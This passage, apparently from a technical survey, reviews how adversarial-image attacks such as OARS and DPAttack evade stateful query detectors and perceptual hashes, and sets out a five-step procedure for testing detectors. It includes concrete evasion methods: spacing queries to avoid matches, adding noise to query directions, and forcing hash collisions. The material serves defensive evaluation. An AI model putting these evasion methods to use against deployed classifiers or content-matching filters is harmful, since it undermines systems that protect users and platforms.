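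Hooda and colleagues also derive a limit for fingerprints that vary continuously with the image, but it is of little use for judging real attacks. It falls well below 100% only when the noise moves a picture at least as far as the average distance between two unrelated pictures. Their measurements are more informative. In tests with up to a million images, Blacklight and PIHA both needed a higher false positive rate to keep the same detection rate as the noise increased. On ImageNet, both did badly once the standard deviation of the noise exceeded 0.01, or about 2.5 steps if the scale runs from 0 to 1.

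### Results against Blacklight and PIHA

Feng and colleagues added OARS to six attacks and ran each on 100 images. NES and Square Attack used the classifier's probabilities, and the others used only its labels. QEBA is a version of HopSkipJumpAttack that draws its noise from a smaller set of patterns, and SurFree tries random directions without estimating a gradient. The attacks could make up to 100,000 queries, and the perturbation bound was 0.05, or about 13 steps, which is looser than the usual 8. The numbers in brackets are average queries per successful attack on CIFAR-10.

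| Attack | Blacklight, attack ends at first refusal | Blacklight, refused queries replaced | Blacklight, full OARS | PIHA, full OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 0% | 99% (1,540) | 83% (1,646) |
| Square Attack | 0% | 0% | 93% (218) | 99% (191) |
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 0% | 0% | 82% (1,615) | 76% (2,811) |
| QEBA | 0% | 0% | 98% (1,294) | 95% (1,384) |
| SurFree | 0% | 79% | 81% (145) | 67% (155) |
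| Boundary Attack | 0% | 7% | 98% (3,302) | 90% (915) |

The first column somewhat overstates Blacklight's strength, because a real attacker could continue after a refusal. In the second column, the attacker does continue, and SurFree succeeds nearly as often as with full OARS because it can easily replace one random direction with another. NES still fails every time, because it needs many answers from around the same point and gets them only after finding a query spacing that avoids a match. When the Blacklight test was repeated on 1,000 images, success rates were similar, at 83% to 99%.

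The attacks were harder to carry out on ImageNet. Against Blacklight, NES succeeded every time but needed 10,551 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on half the images with 27,620 queries, and Boundary Attack succeeded on 38%. PIHA was no better at stopping attacks overall, and SurFree evaded it on every ImageNet image with an average of 1,892 queries.

These extra queries cost little. Feng and colleagues put the price of commercial services at $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier, NES needs about 900 queries without a defense and about 640 more with Blacklight, which adds less than $1. The largest increase was about $18 per adversarial image, for HopSkipJumpAttack on ImageNet. Adjusting an attack to a new collection of images took about 1,000 further queries, but the attacker needs to do this only once.

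### Changing the detector

Making the detector stricter doesn't stop these attacks. Feng and colleagues changed Blacklight's rule so that a query collides when it shares about 15 of its 50 hashes with an earlier one, instead of about 25. The false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million small photographs, yet every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The attacks adjusted automatically, because a stricter rule only changes the distance that their first stage finds.

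Other settings made little difference. Feng and colleagues tried coarser and finer rounding, and longer and shorter segments, while keeping the false positive rate at 0.2%. All six attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time with every setting.

Feng and colleagues also replaced Blacklight's fingerprint with two perceptual hashes, PHash and Facebook's PDQ. NES with OARS still succeeded 99% of the time against PHash and 96% against PDQ. These hashes tolerate larger changes than Blacklight's fingerprint does, but the attacker could find a spacing between queries that avoided a match and was still useful for the attack. The researchers describe this test as preliminary and give no false positive rates for it.

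Running Blacklight and PIHA together, so that each query has to pass both, adds little protection against most of the attacks tested. An attacker can treat the pair as a single detector that rejects more queries. Attack success rates against the pair ranged from 63% for SurFree to 95% for Square Attack. For five of the six attacks, the success rate was at most 9 percentage points lower than against PIHA alone, and for Boundary Attack it was only one point lower. The pair also produces more false positives, because an honest query can trigger either detector.

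A service could hide its refusals by returning random labels or noisy probabilities. Feng and colleagues argue against this but did not test it. They expect an attacker to recognise random answers from their statistical pattern. Random labels would also harm honest users, because someone who sends the same picture twice might get a wrong label the second time, which would count as an adversarial example with no perturbation. A service could avoid this error by repeating the label of the matching image, as the 2020 judgment layer does. The OARS experiments don't cover that design, so they don't show how well an attacker could find the safe spacing without visible refusals.

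When a service bans accounts, an attacker loses one each time the detector catches them. But stateful detection reacts only after about 50 queries, and newer attacks need few queries in total. Feng and colleagues first checked whether the service kept a separate record for each account, which took about 50 queries and one extra account. They then ran ordinary attacks without OARS and opened a new account after each ban. Square Attack needed 2 accounts per adversarial image, SurFree 3 and HopSkipJumpAttack 21. Boundary Attack needed 14 accounts, whereas it had set off 288 alarms in the original 2019 evaluation. The two tests used different goals and distance measures, so the drop isn't due only to better attack methods.

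Banning accounts after fewer queries would force attackers to use more accounts, but it would also ban more honest customers. None of these tests combines bans with a shared store. Combining them could mean that OARS needs more accounts, because its search for a safe spacing relies on refusals and each refusal could count towards a ban.

### Judging the whole series of queries

OARS keeps each query just far enough from its nearest neighbour to avoid a match, but the queries still cluster around one picture. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Shaofei Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents QPA, a detector that looks for such clusters. QPA links each new query to the most similar earlier one, so related queries form a growing graph. A statistical test discards most harmless graphs, and a graph neural network trained on attack sequences classifies the rest.

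An attacker's queries form a recognisable pattern: many noisy copies of one picture, then many noisy copies of the next. In one test, the NES attack with OARS stopped after 614 queries because the QPA detector kept it from finding a usable direction for changing the image, even though no two of its queries were similar enough to reach the usual alarm threshold.

Across four image collections and six attacks, OARS succeeded about 4% of the time on average against QPA, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. QPA did worst on CIFAR-10, where Square Attack succeeded 20% of the time and QEBA 18%. Li and colleagues explain that these attacks sometimes succeed within ten queries, whereas QPA examines only graphs with more than 15 queries. On frames from face videos, QPA wrongly flagged 0.23%, compared with 31.68% for Blacklight and 23.66% for PIHA.

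These attacks were adaptive in one respect, because OARS received QPA's decision on every query and adjusted to it. But nobody in the study designed an attack to disguise the graph. Li and colleagues only argue that larger steps would ruin the attack and that waiting for QPA's daily reset would take too long. They estimate 333 days per image by dividing an average of 6,721 queries per attack by the roughly 20 that an attacker can send before detection. Some attacks need far fewer queries than this average. SurFree needed about 167 on CIFAR-10, and QPA detected it after about 45, so the same calculation gives four days.

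### An attack that Blacklight never detected

OARS has to trigger some refusals to find how far apart its queries must be. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes DPAttack, which avoids refusals altogether and uses only the predicted label. It starts from a pattern based on the picture's frequencies, which tends to lie closer to the decision boundary than random noise does. It then reverses the pattern in one group of pixels at a time to test which changes help.

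To evade Blacklight, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the direction of each change. Blacklight recognises only very close copies, so modest noise is enough to separate the queries. They tested two versions of the attack on an ImageNet classifier, with at most 100 queries per image and a bound of 0.05:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Success without Blacklight | 44.5% | 48% |
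| Success against Blacklight, no added noise | 22% | 24.5% |
| Success against Blacklight, with noise | 41% | 43% |
| Attacks detected, no added noise | 78% | 76.5% |
| Attacks detected, with noise | 0% | 0% |

The noise lowered the attack's success rate by at most five percentage points, so the small number of queries, rather than Blacklight, caused nearly all of its remaining failures. Other label-only attacks, which did not use such noise, triggered Blacklight 95% to 100% of the time.

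Liu and colleagues also compared DPAttack with an earlier randomised method, Certifiable Attack, on another ImageNet classifier. Both attacks always succeeded and Blacklight detected neither, but DPAttack needed an average of 16 queries instead of 603. The changes to the images were much larger in this test. Their average L2 distance was 31.3, which is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 20 out of 255, if the distance was calculated with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

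Lee and colleagues found another way past Blacklight that needs little probing. They changed one randomly chosen pixel in each segment-sized block by enough to alter the hash of every segment that contains it. With this change, Boundary Attack produced an adversarial image that Blacklight missed, though they give no success rate.

Short attacks are also a problem for detectors that analyze a series of queries. Successful DPAttack runs against Blacklight took a median of 26 to 31 queries. QPA needs about 18 on average to detect ordinary attacks on ImageNet, so attacks this short leave it little margin. Liu and colleagues did not test any stateful detector other than Blacklight.

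### Using the order of the confidence scores

The two-stage detector that Lee and colleagues published in 2026 can match more distant pictures than Blacklight does. Its first stage rounds pixel values to steps of 80 instead of Blacklight's 50, and rounds some of them up at random so that an attacker can't easily locate the threshold. The looser matching sends more harmless sequences to the second stage, which is meant to clear them.

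The second stage takes the class predicted for the first image in a group and follows the probability of that class through the later images. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, which checks whether values in a series depend on earlier ones:

Q = n(n + 2) · Σₖ ρₖ² / (n − k)

Here n is the number of queries, and ρₖ is the correlation between the probabilities and those k queries earlier. Suppose a group has 15 queries and the test compares only neighbouring ones. If the correlation is 0.6, Q is 6.6, and independent values would produce a Q at least that high about 1% of the time. If the correlation is 0.3, Q is 1.6, and the chance is about 20%. The detector raises an alarm when this chance is below 2.5%, so it would flag the group only in the first case.

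Lee and colleagues tested only the first stage against OARS. They ran the OARS versions of HopSkipJumpAttack and Boundary Attack on 20 images from each of two datasets, and neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJumpAttack needed noise of up to about 14 steps to avoid a match, roughly twice as much as it needed against Blacklight.

The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence because the re-run attacks were evidently much less effective than the originals. They also scored 0% against Blacklight, where Feng and colleagues had reached 82% and 98%. The ImageNet result is more informative because the attacks beat Blacklight on 35% and 55% of images, close to the 50% and 38% that Feng and colleagues reported. But the test used only 20 images, and an attack with a true success rate of 14% would fail on all 20 about one time in twenty.

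Nobody has tested the second stage against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker might break up the pattern in the probabilities by sending the noisy copies in random order or by mixing in similar pictures unrelated to the attack. Lee and colleagues argue that the first stage already forces attackers to add too much noise, but an attack that evades the first stage never reaches the second. The second stage can only clear sequences that the first has flagged, so an attacker who learns to imitate a harmless sequence could use it to get a flagged attack cleared.

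## Whether perceptual hashes withstand deliberate changes

Every hash detector relies on the assumption that similar-looking images have similar codes, even when someone has deliberately altered one of them. Most tests of this assumption concern another use of perceptual hashes, in which online services check uploaded pictures against lists of known illegal images, mainly of child sexual abuse.

*Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) examines three perceptual hashes. Microsoft released PhotoDNA in 2009, and more than 70 companies use it. It produces a 1,152-bit hash. PDQ, which Meta released in 2019, resembles pHash but produces a 256-bit hash. NeuralHash, which Apple released in 2021, uses a neural network to compute a 96-bit hash.

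Prokos, Fendley and colleagues (2023) point out in *Squint Hard Enough* that nobody expected perceptual hashes to resist attackers, and that PDQ's specification warns of this.

### Evasion and forced collision

An attacker can defeat a perceptual hash by altering a copy of an image so that its hash no longer matches the original's (evasion), or by altering an unrelated image so that its hash does match (forced collision).

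Evasion would let an attacker's queries pass through a query store as if they were unrelated. A forced collision could make the store refuse an honest user's picture. It could do more harm in a system that answers a match with the stored image's label, as Liu and colleagues' judgment layer does. If an attacker altered a photograph until its hash matched that of a stored image from another class, the system would return the stored image's label without running the classifier, so even a perfect classifier would not prevent the error.

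Services that search for illegal images have a person check each match to limit the harm from forced collisions. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends such checks where the stakes are high. A query store has to decide within milliseconds, so it can't rely on human checks.

### Evasion in the 2021 studies

Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye tested evasion in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*. They built lists of 100,000 photographs and attacked 10,000 listed images in total, testing PDQ, two versions of pHash and two simpler hashes. Every attack produced a copy that no longer matched its original, except for one attack against one of the simpler hashes.

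An attack counted as successful if the distance between the original and altered images' codes exceeded the system's threshold. The attack had no fixed limit on how much it could change the picture, and it used larger changes whenever smaller ones failed. Jain and colleagues measured the change as a root mean square per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the loosest threshold for each hash, a change of 0.10 was enough for the attack to succeed on 73.4% of images against PDQ and 83.5% against standard pHash. A change of 0.10 is about 25 steps out of 255, roughly three times the usual perturbation bound for adversarial images, though Jain and colleagues describe changes of this size as imperceptible.

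For one version of pHash, which keeps the 64 frequency values as numbers instead of turning them into bits, they also proved a limit on what any attacker can achieve. If δ is the change to the shrunken 32 by 32 picture and A is the step that computes the frequency values, then

‖Aδ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₂

The code therefore can't change more than the shrunken picture does. An adversarial image within 8/255 of its original still differs by at most 8/255 per value after averaging and shrinking, so its code can change by at most 32 · 8/255, or about 1.0. With a threshold of 1.1, one of the three that Jain and colleagues tested, the image would always match its original.

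Their estimates imply that, at that threshold, about 4% of unrelated images would match something on a list of 100,000, compared with 0.4% at a threshold of 0.6. The guarantee is also weaker for a query store, because two queries on opposite sides of the original can be twice as far from each other as either is from the original. Standard pHash has no such guarantee, since a tiny change can flip a bit computed from a value close to the median.

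False matches become much more common as the list of stored pictures grows. pHash's suggested threshold of 22 differing bits may suit a comparison of two pictures, but with 100,000 stored pictures, even a stricter threshold of 14 bits matched 73% of unrelated images. Adding altered copies to the list is unlikely to help much, because the copies' hashes also differ from one another. When Jain and colleagues made 50 altered versions of the same picture, the hashes typically differed from one another by about as much as the threshold.

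In *It's Not What It Looks Like* (2021), Hao, Luo and colleagues tested whether altered images could evade four image search engines. They had no access to the engines' matching methods, so they altered the images on their own computers to evade pHash instead. They then checked by hand whether each engine still listed a true match among its first ten results. The main test used 50 photographs of faces.

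| Search engine | True match found for the unaltered photograph | True match found for the altered photograph |
|---|---|---|
| TinEye | 100% | 0% |
| Google | 96% | 36% |
| Yandex | 86% | 58% |
| Bing | 34% | 0% |

The paper reports complete success against both TinEye and Bing, but Bing found only a third of the photographs before they were altered. The engines may use more than a perceptual hash, so these results don't measure the weakness of any one hash.

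Hao and colleagues attribute the success of such attacks to a difference in computing effort. A search engine compares each picture with billions of others, so its hash must be quick to compute. An attacker who works on a few pictures has time for a slower measure that follows human vision more closely, and can use it to find changes that greatly alter the hash but are hard for people to notice.

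Combining hashes did not prevent evasion. In a controlled test, Hao and colleagues built a search system that used five hashes and returned an image if any of them matched. An attack that targeted all five still hid the original image every time. Keeping the choice of hash secret gave only partial protection. Images altered to evade pHash alone also hid the original from systems that used one of four other hashes in 32% to 66% of searches, and a stronger version of the attack raised the range to 72% to 84%.

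### Why a later test disagreed

Madden and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash are notably robust. They counted an evasion attack as successful only if it changed at least 30% of the hash's bits, kept the distortion below 0.1, and computed no more than about 5,000 hashes. They chose 30% because the hashes of most pairs of unrelated images differ by more than that.

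The following table shows the highest success rate among the attacks they tried on 100 images, with the required change in the code varied:

| Share of bits that had to change | PhotoDNA | NeuralHash | PDQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 99% | 64% |
| 20% | 100% | 77% | 10% |
| 30% | 92% | 28% | 1% |
| 40% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Even at their chosen setting, the attack evaded PhotoDNA on nearly every image, so their general conclusion fits PDQ much better than PhotoDNA. The 30% requirement is also stricter than many attackers would face, because an altered image only has to exceed the system's threshold, and operators have reason to keep thresholds low to avoid false matches. Hao and colleagues settled on 20% for pHash.

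*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) used a far weaker criterion in one set of tests on 10,000 images, counting any change to NeuralHash's code as a success. The attacks succeeded on a large majority of the images. Changing one bit would defeat a system that requires identical codes, but not one that tolerates a few differing bits.

Results from two attacks on PDQ give an estimate of how much limits on distortion and hash computations reduce success. Jain and colleagues' attack succeeded on every image when distortion was unlimited, and on 73% when it had to keep distortion within 0.10 and change more than 90 of the 256 bits. It could compute up to 8 million hashes per image, though most images needed far fewer. Madden and colleagues' attack stopped at about 5,000 hashes per image and succeeded on 1%, although it had to change only 77 bits. The limit on hash computations therefore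 probably explains most of the gap between 73% and 1%, but the two attacks also searched in different ways.

Whether 5,000 is realistic depends on who has the hash software. PDQ's design is public, and Prokos and colleagues used what appeared to be a leaked copy of PhotoDNA, although Madden and colleagues argue that companies keep their algorithms private. Someone with a working copy can compute millions of hashes without any service noticing. Madden and colleagues' figure also partly reflects their slow software, which limited how many hashes they could compute.

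A query store can keep its hash on the server, where an attacker sees only which queries the server refuses. Even so, a query store using PDQ did little to stop the attack by Feng and colleagues. One likely reason is that the perturbation bound applies only to the final adversarial image, so earlier queries can be noisier and avoid a match more easily.

Madden and colleagues also tried a defence that randomly flips 10% of the code's bits. It cut the highest attack success rate from 92% to 27% for PhotoDNA and from 28% to 2% for NeuralHash. For PhotoDNA, flipping 20% or 30% of the bits gave the same rate as flipping 10%, which is surprising if the added noise is what stops the attack. They don't report how many genuine matches the flipped bits would break.

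### Forcing unrelated images to match

Forcing a collision is usually harder than evasion, because the attacker has to reach one particular code instead of moving away from one. Prokos and colleagues produced collisions for both PhotoDNA and PDQ, and found PDQ somewhat more resistant. According to Madden and colleagues, the PhotoDNA attack succeeded on 83% of images with about 2 million hash computations and a distortion of 0.19. The PDQ attack succeeded on every image with about 600,000 computations, but the distortion was 0.42, more than 100 steps out of 255.

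Madden and colleagues could not force a single collision within the limits they set. They required the altered image's code to differ from the target's by less than 10%, whereas the success rates they quote from Prokos and colleagues allow 30%. These two results are also compatible, because an attacker can force a loose match by changing the picture heavily and computing many hashes, but the attacks that Madden and colleagues tried could not force a close match with smaller changes and fewer hashes.

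Better attacks may make perceptual hashes easier to manipulate. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Targeted Black-Box Attacks on Perceptual Hash Algorithms* (Krylov, Rakhov and colleagues, July 2026) automates the search for such attacks. Its system uses a language model to evolve attack programs from a starting set. It gives each program a score that combines the success rate, the number of hash computations and the distortion, with lower scores being better.

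Krylov and colleagues tested the programs on 30 pairs of images. The best evolved program scored only 8.1% lower than the best starting program for PhotoDNA, but 34.0% lower for pHash, 38.3% for PDQ and 41.2% for NeuralHash. They report that their programs succeeded at least about as often as existing black-box attacks, with far fewer hash computations and less distortion. The percentages don't measure the increase in collisions, because an attack that uses fewer computations or is less visible also lowers the score. Still, the results suggest that a hash that withstands current attacks limited to 5,000 computations may not withstand future attacks with the same limit.

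*Media Integrity and Authentication* suggests longer codes as a possible defence against both kinds of attack, though they need more computation and storage. But length alone is not enough, because PhotoDNA has the longest code of the three hashes that Madden and colleagues tested and was the easiest to evade.

### Strengthening a hash already in use

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) presents DualShield, which protects an existing hash without retraining it. Before a platform publishes an image, DualShield alters it slightly, by at most 16/255 per value, so that later copies will match it more reliably. When someone uploads a picture, DualShield adds random noise to both the upload and the stored image, compares their hashes, repeats this many times and takes the majority decision.

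The second part, randomised smoothing, comes with a guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and p is a cautious lower estimate of the share of noisy comparisons that match, then no change to the upload with an L2 size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can turn the match into a non-match. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, R is 0.13. Sun and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons to estimate p and accepted a 0.1% risk of overestimating it. Even if all 5,000 match, p is only 0.9986, which gives R = 0.2993.

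They report exactly this average radius for seven of the eight hashes they tested, and 0.2987 for the eighth, NeuralHash. The radius therefore reflects the noise level and the number of comparisons, and can't be used to rank the hashes by strength. It is also very small. The images had 512 by 512 pixels and three colour channels, so an L2 change of 0.3 averages less than a tenth of a step per value. Changing every value by 8 steps gives an L2 distance of about 28, more than 90 times the guaranteed radius.

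Beyond that radius, the evidence comes from test attacks. Sun and colleagues tested DualShield against a white-box attacker who knew the hash and the defence in full and could make L2 changes of up to 40, 90 or 180. Averaged over the three limits, DualShield cut the attacker's success rate from 98.6% to 11.8%. With DualShield, the rate was 0.09% at the smallest limit, 4.6% at the middle one and 30.8% at the largest, where the changes also badly degraded the picture. The success rate of black-box attacks, limited to 1,500 queries, fell from 20.6% to 1.3%.

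The result at size 40 is encouraging for detecting adversarial images, because any change within 8/255 has a size below 40. However, the published description of the white-box attack does not mention averaging over the defence's random noise, which is how Carlini and Wagner defeated a randomised detector. A stronger adaptive attack might therefore do better.

The averages also include C-PDQ, which matched every pair of unrelated images in the test. Its evasion rate of 0% is meaningless because a hash that matches everything also matches altered copies. Without C-PDQ, the average white-box success rate under DualShield is 13.5%.

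DualShield also made some hashes less tolerant of ordinary editing. For the SSCD hash, the share of edited copies that escaped a match rose from 0.5% to 23.6%, mainly because of cropping and rotation. The changes made to images before publication were nearly invisible for C-PDQ but visibly changed the texture for some other hashes. Sun and colleagues checked how often unrelated images matched by chance, but did not test forced collisions.

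A platform could use both parts of DualShield to recognise adversarial versions of photographs it has published. A query store could use only the smoothing, because the attacker supplies both images being compared. White-box attacks still succeeded 43.8% of the time against smoothing alone. Smoothing also requires at least 100 noisy comparisons per pair, which is too slow for searching a million stored queries. A service could first use an ordinary hash search to pick out a few candidates, but this search would miss the right candidate for a query that evades the hash unless its threshold were much looser.

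## Testing a detector before relying on it

The tests of perceptual hashes disagreed largely because they allowed attackers different amounts of computation and distortion. Results for activation detectors depend just as much on the choice of attack, so anyone who plans to rely on a detector needs a fixed procedure for testing it. Much of the advice behind the five steps below comes from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). Steps 3 and 4 apply to detectors that check one image at a time, and step 5 applies to query stores.

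### Step 1: state what the attacker knows and may change

The tester writes down the attacker's goal (any wrong label, or a particular one), what the attacker knows, and the perturbation bound, which limits how much the attacker may change the image. Without these, no experiment could disprove the claim that the detector works. AmI's paper, for example, stated no bound.

The tester should assume that the attacker knows how the detector works, so a detector that works only while its design stays secret fails this step. The owner may still keep a small secret, such as Blacklight's salt, if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker can't work it out from the service's outputs. A defence that adds the same secret random numbers to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can work out the numbers by subtracting the output they expected from the one they received.

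### Step 2: fix the false positive rate on clean data

The tester sets the threshold on clean images not used for training, then measures the false positive rate on other clean images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far reserved 15% of their training images for setting thresholds. They aimed for a false positive rate of 5% and observed 5.13% to 5.55% on test images. The detector fails this test if the rate is much higher than planned, as when SAEgis flagged 22% of clean images from a new source instead of 2%.

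Small test sets can hide this failure. If a detector flags none of n clean images, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 clean images with no false alarms. The clean set should also include noisy images, because some services can reject adversarial images but must accept ordinary noisy ones.

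Results at one threshold are not enough to judge a detector. On CIFAR-10, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier caught 39% of PGD attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, but only 22% at 1%. Chen and colleagues set their query detector to a false positive rate of 0.1% and warned that a real service might need a lower rate.

### Step 3: try high-confidence attacks that ignore the detector

Next, the tester attacks only the classifier, but aims for high confidence in the wrong label and tries again after each detection, as Carlini did with AmI. The tester should repeat this attack at several confidence levels, because some detectors catch only images that are unusually close to the decision boundary or unusually far beyond it. The detector fails if its detection rate drops sharply at any level or if a few retries get past it.

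Testing a detector against attacks made without knowledge of it takes little effort and rules out many designs. Carlini and Wagner found that several of the ten detectors they tested missed such attacks. Passing this test proves little, however. Carlini and colleagues call it a bare minimum, and they report that Carlini and Wagner regret not making clear that they included it only to expose the weakest detectors.

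### Step 4: attack the classifier and the detector together

The tester now builds the detector's own score into the attack, using the joint objective, orthogonal steps and feature matching. Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest attack that covers the whole defence, because it is easier to see why a simple attack fails. They also warn against a loss that can improve while the attack gets worse, because even a perfect search may then settle on the worse attack.

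If the attack succeeds, the detector has failed. If it doesn't, the tester has to rule out a faulty attack, and Carlini and colleagues list several warning signs:

| Warning sign | Likely problem with the attack |
|---|---|
| A larger perturbation bound brings no more successes | The search gets stuck |
| The attack still fails when the bound is enormous | The loss or the gradients are misleading |
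| One large step works better than many small ones | The step size or the gradients are wrong |
| An attack without gradients beats one that uses them | The defence hides the useful gradients |
| Doubling the number of steps brings more successes | The search stopped too early |
| Random changes succeed where the attack fails | The search is worse than guessing |

One paper reported nearly 40% accuracy for its defence at an L∞ bound of 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. At that bound, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Tramèr and colleagues cut the defence's accuracy to 5% at a bound of 0.031, about 8/255.

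Another defence kept only the largest activations in each layer, which made the network's output jump unpredictably and its gradients nearly useless. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoother gradient from 20,000 small changes to the image, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. Both defences were classifiers, but misleading gradients can also make a detector look strong.

The attacks also need to differ from one another. *GraphRectify* reports a final test with four attacks designed to account for the detector, but all four used gradients, so a defence that hides its gradients could defeat them all. At least one attack should not use gradients.

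The tester should then combine the results image by image. If two attacks each succeed on half the images, the detector may fail on 50% to 100% of them, depending on how much the two halves overlap.

### Step 5: let the attacker react to a query store, and count the cost

When testing a query store, the tester lets the attack continue after each refusal and adjust its queries, as OARS does. The attacker should also have several accounts and be able to hide the attack among ordinary queries, as Lee and colleagues assume.

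Li and colleagues evaluate Blacklight by the share of attacks it detects before they succeed and the share of attack queries it flags. An attack can be detected early and have many of its queries flagged but still produce an adversarial image, so the tester also needs to measure the attack success rate.

The cost of each success matters too. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, calculate it as

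cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number the system flags, c₀ is the basic price of a query, and c_flagged is the extra penalty for being flagged, such as a lost account. The formula was written for content filters, where a flagged query is one the filter classifies as bad, but it also suits a query store's refusals and bans.

Chen and colleagues' most effective attack on their own detector needed about $20 of queries and set off 97 alarms. If the attacker also loses a $10 account with each alarm, the total rises to about $990. If accounts are free, the total stays at about $20, and the detector adds almost nothing to the attacker's cost.

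An attacker can also avoid alarms by waiting for the store to empty. If the store keeps each query for 100 hours, avoiding all 97 alarms this way takes 9,700 hours, or more than a year.

Attacks that make fewer flagged queries can need many more unflagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues designed a version of HopSkipJumpAttack that cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but multiplied unflagged ones by 350 to 1,400. They estimate that such attacks are worthwhile only if a flagged query costs about 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) also criticises earlier stealthy attacks for ignoring the cost of unflagged queries, which can number in the millions for every hundred flagged.

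Even the stealthy attacks may be noticed. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a system's defenders. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both counts, so that readers can calculate an attack's cost using their own prices. The store has failed if an adversarial image costs less to make than it is worth to the attacker.

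### Planting an adversarial image

When an attack in step 4 finds nothing, either no adversarial image exists within the bound or the attack missed it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed a test that can expose a weak attack. They change the network so that an adversarial image must exist, then check whether the attack finds it:

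1. Take a clean image and make two sets of randomly altered copies, one well inside the perturbation bound and one exactly at its edge.
2. Replace the classifier's last layer with a new one, trained to give the clean image and the inner copies one label and the edge copies another. Skip the image if the new layer can't separate them perfectly.
3. Run the original attack on the modified network. Every edge copy is now an adversarial image, because it lies within the bound and has a different label from the clean image.
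4. Repeat this for many images. The attack passes if it finds an adversarial image at least 95% of the time.

A detector needs two versions of the test. In the regular version, the tester redraws the edge copies until the detector accepts them, so the attack has to find an image that changes the label without raising an alarm. An attack that doesn't account for the detector could still pass this version if the detector rarely reacts to these images. In the inverted version, the detector flags all the edge copies, and the attack has to find an image that changes the label and raises an alarm. An attack that passes both versions must be taking the detector into account.

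Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, three of which were detectors. Eleven of the evaluations failed. Stronger attacks have since broken all thirteen defences.

Nobody had previously re-tested one of the detectors, which examines the classifier's activations. The attack in its original evaluation ignored the detector and scored 26% on the regular version of the test and 63% on the inverted version. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with a feature-matching attack, which scored 99%. The new attack reduced the defence's accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

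The test can also expose ordinary software errors. In the evaluation of one classifier, the attack found the planted images only 4% of the time, because part of the network kept changing while the attack ran. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted image, and the classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 60% to at most 1%.

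Two evaluations passed despite being flawed. In one, the attack worked properly, but the testers had set it to move images away from the predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. In the other, the planted images were so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

To avoid that second problem, the tester starts with the hardest version of the test, in which few images count as adversarial, and makes the test easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. The tester then runs a random search with about as many tries as the attack had. If the random search succeeds nearly as often, the attack's success is no evidence that the attack is strong.

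An attack with a low score can still break a detector. The attack that Bryniarski and colleagues used to break the trapdoor detector also missed the pass mark, which suggests that an even stronger attack exists. The score matters most when an attack fails and the detector's designers treat that failure as evidence of security.

### What a robust detector would imply

A reader can also check a detector's published rates without running any attack. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a detector robust at distance ε can build a classifier robust at distance ε/2, although the classifier may be extremely slow.

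Here "detector" means the whole system, which gives each image either a label or an alarm. It is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it gives x the right label and gives every image within ε of x either the right label or an alarm. The classifier handles an incoming image x̂ as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it raises an alarm, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
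3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If it raises an alarm, the search must find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image x′ first, but

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

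so x′ is also within ε of x. The detector accepted x′, so its label must be right too. The classifier therefore returns the right label in every case.

For example, x might be a single pixel with the value 100 and the correct label "cat", with ε = 8. For every value from 92 to 108, the detector either returns "cat" or raises an alarm. If the attacker sends 104 and the detector raises an alarm, the classifier searches from 100 to 108 for a value that the detector accepts. It is certain to find 100, and any other accepted value in that range is also labeled "cat".

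The search makes the classifier slow. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, each of an image's 3,072 values can move by up to 4 steps in either direction, so there are up to 9^3072 images to search.

The argument also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be used to build a slow detector that is robust at ε. The detector raises an alarm whenever two images within ε/2 of the input get different labels, so it also flags clean images on which the classifier isn't robust.

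To check a published detector, Tramèr first estimates its robust accuracy, the share of images on which it is robust:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's error rate on clean images)

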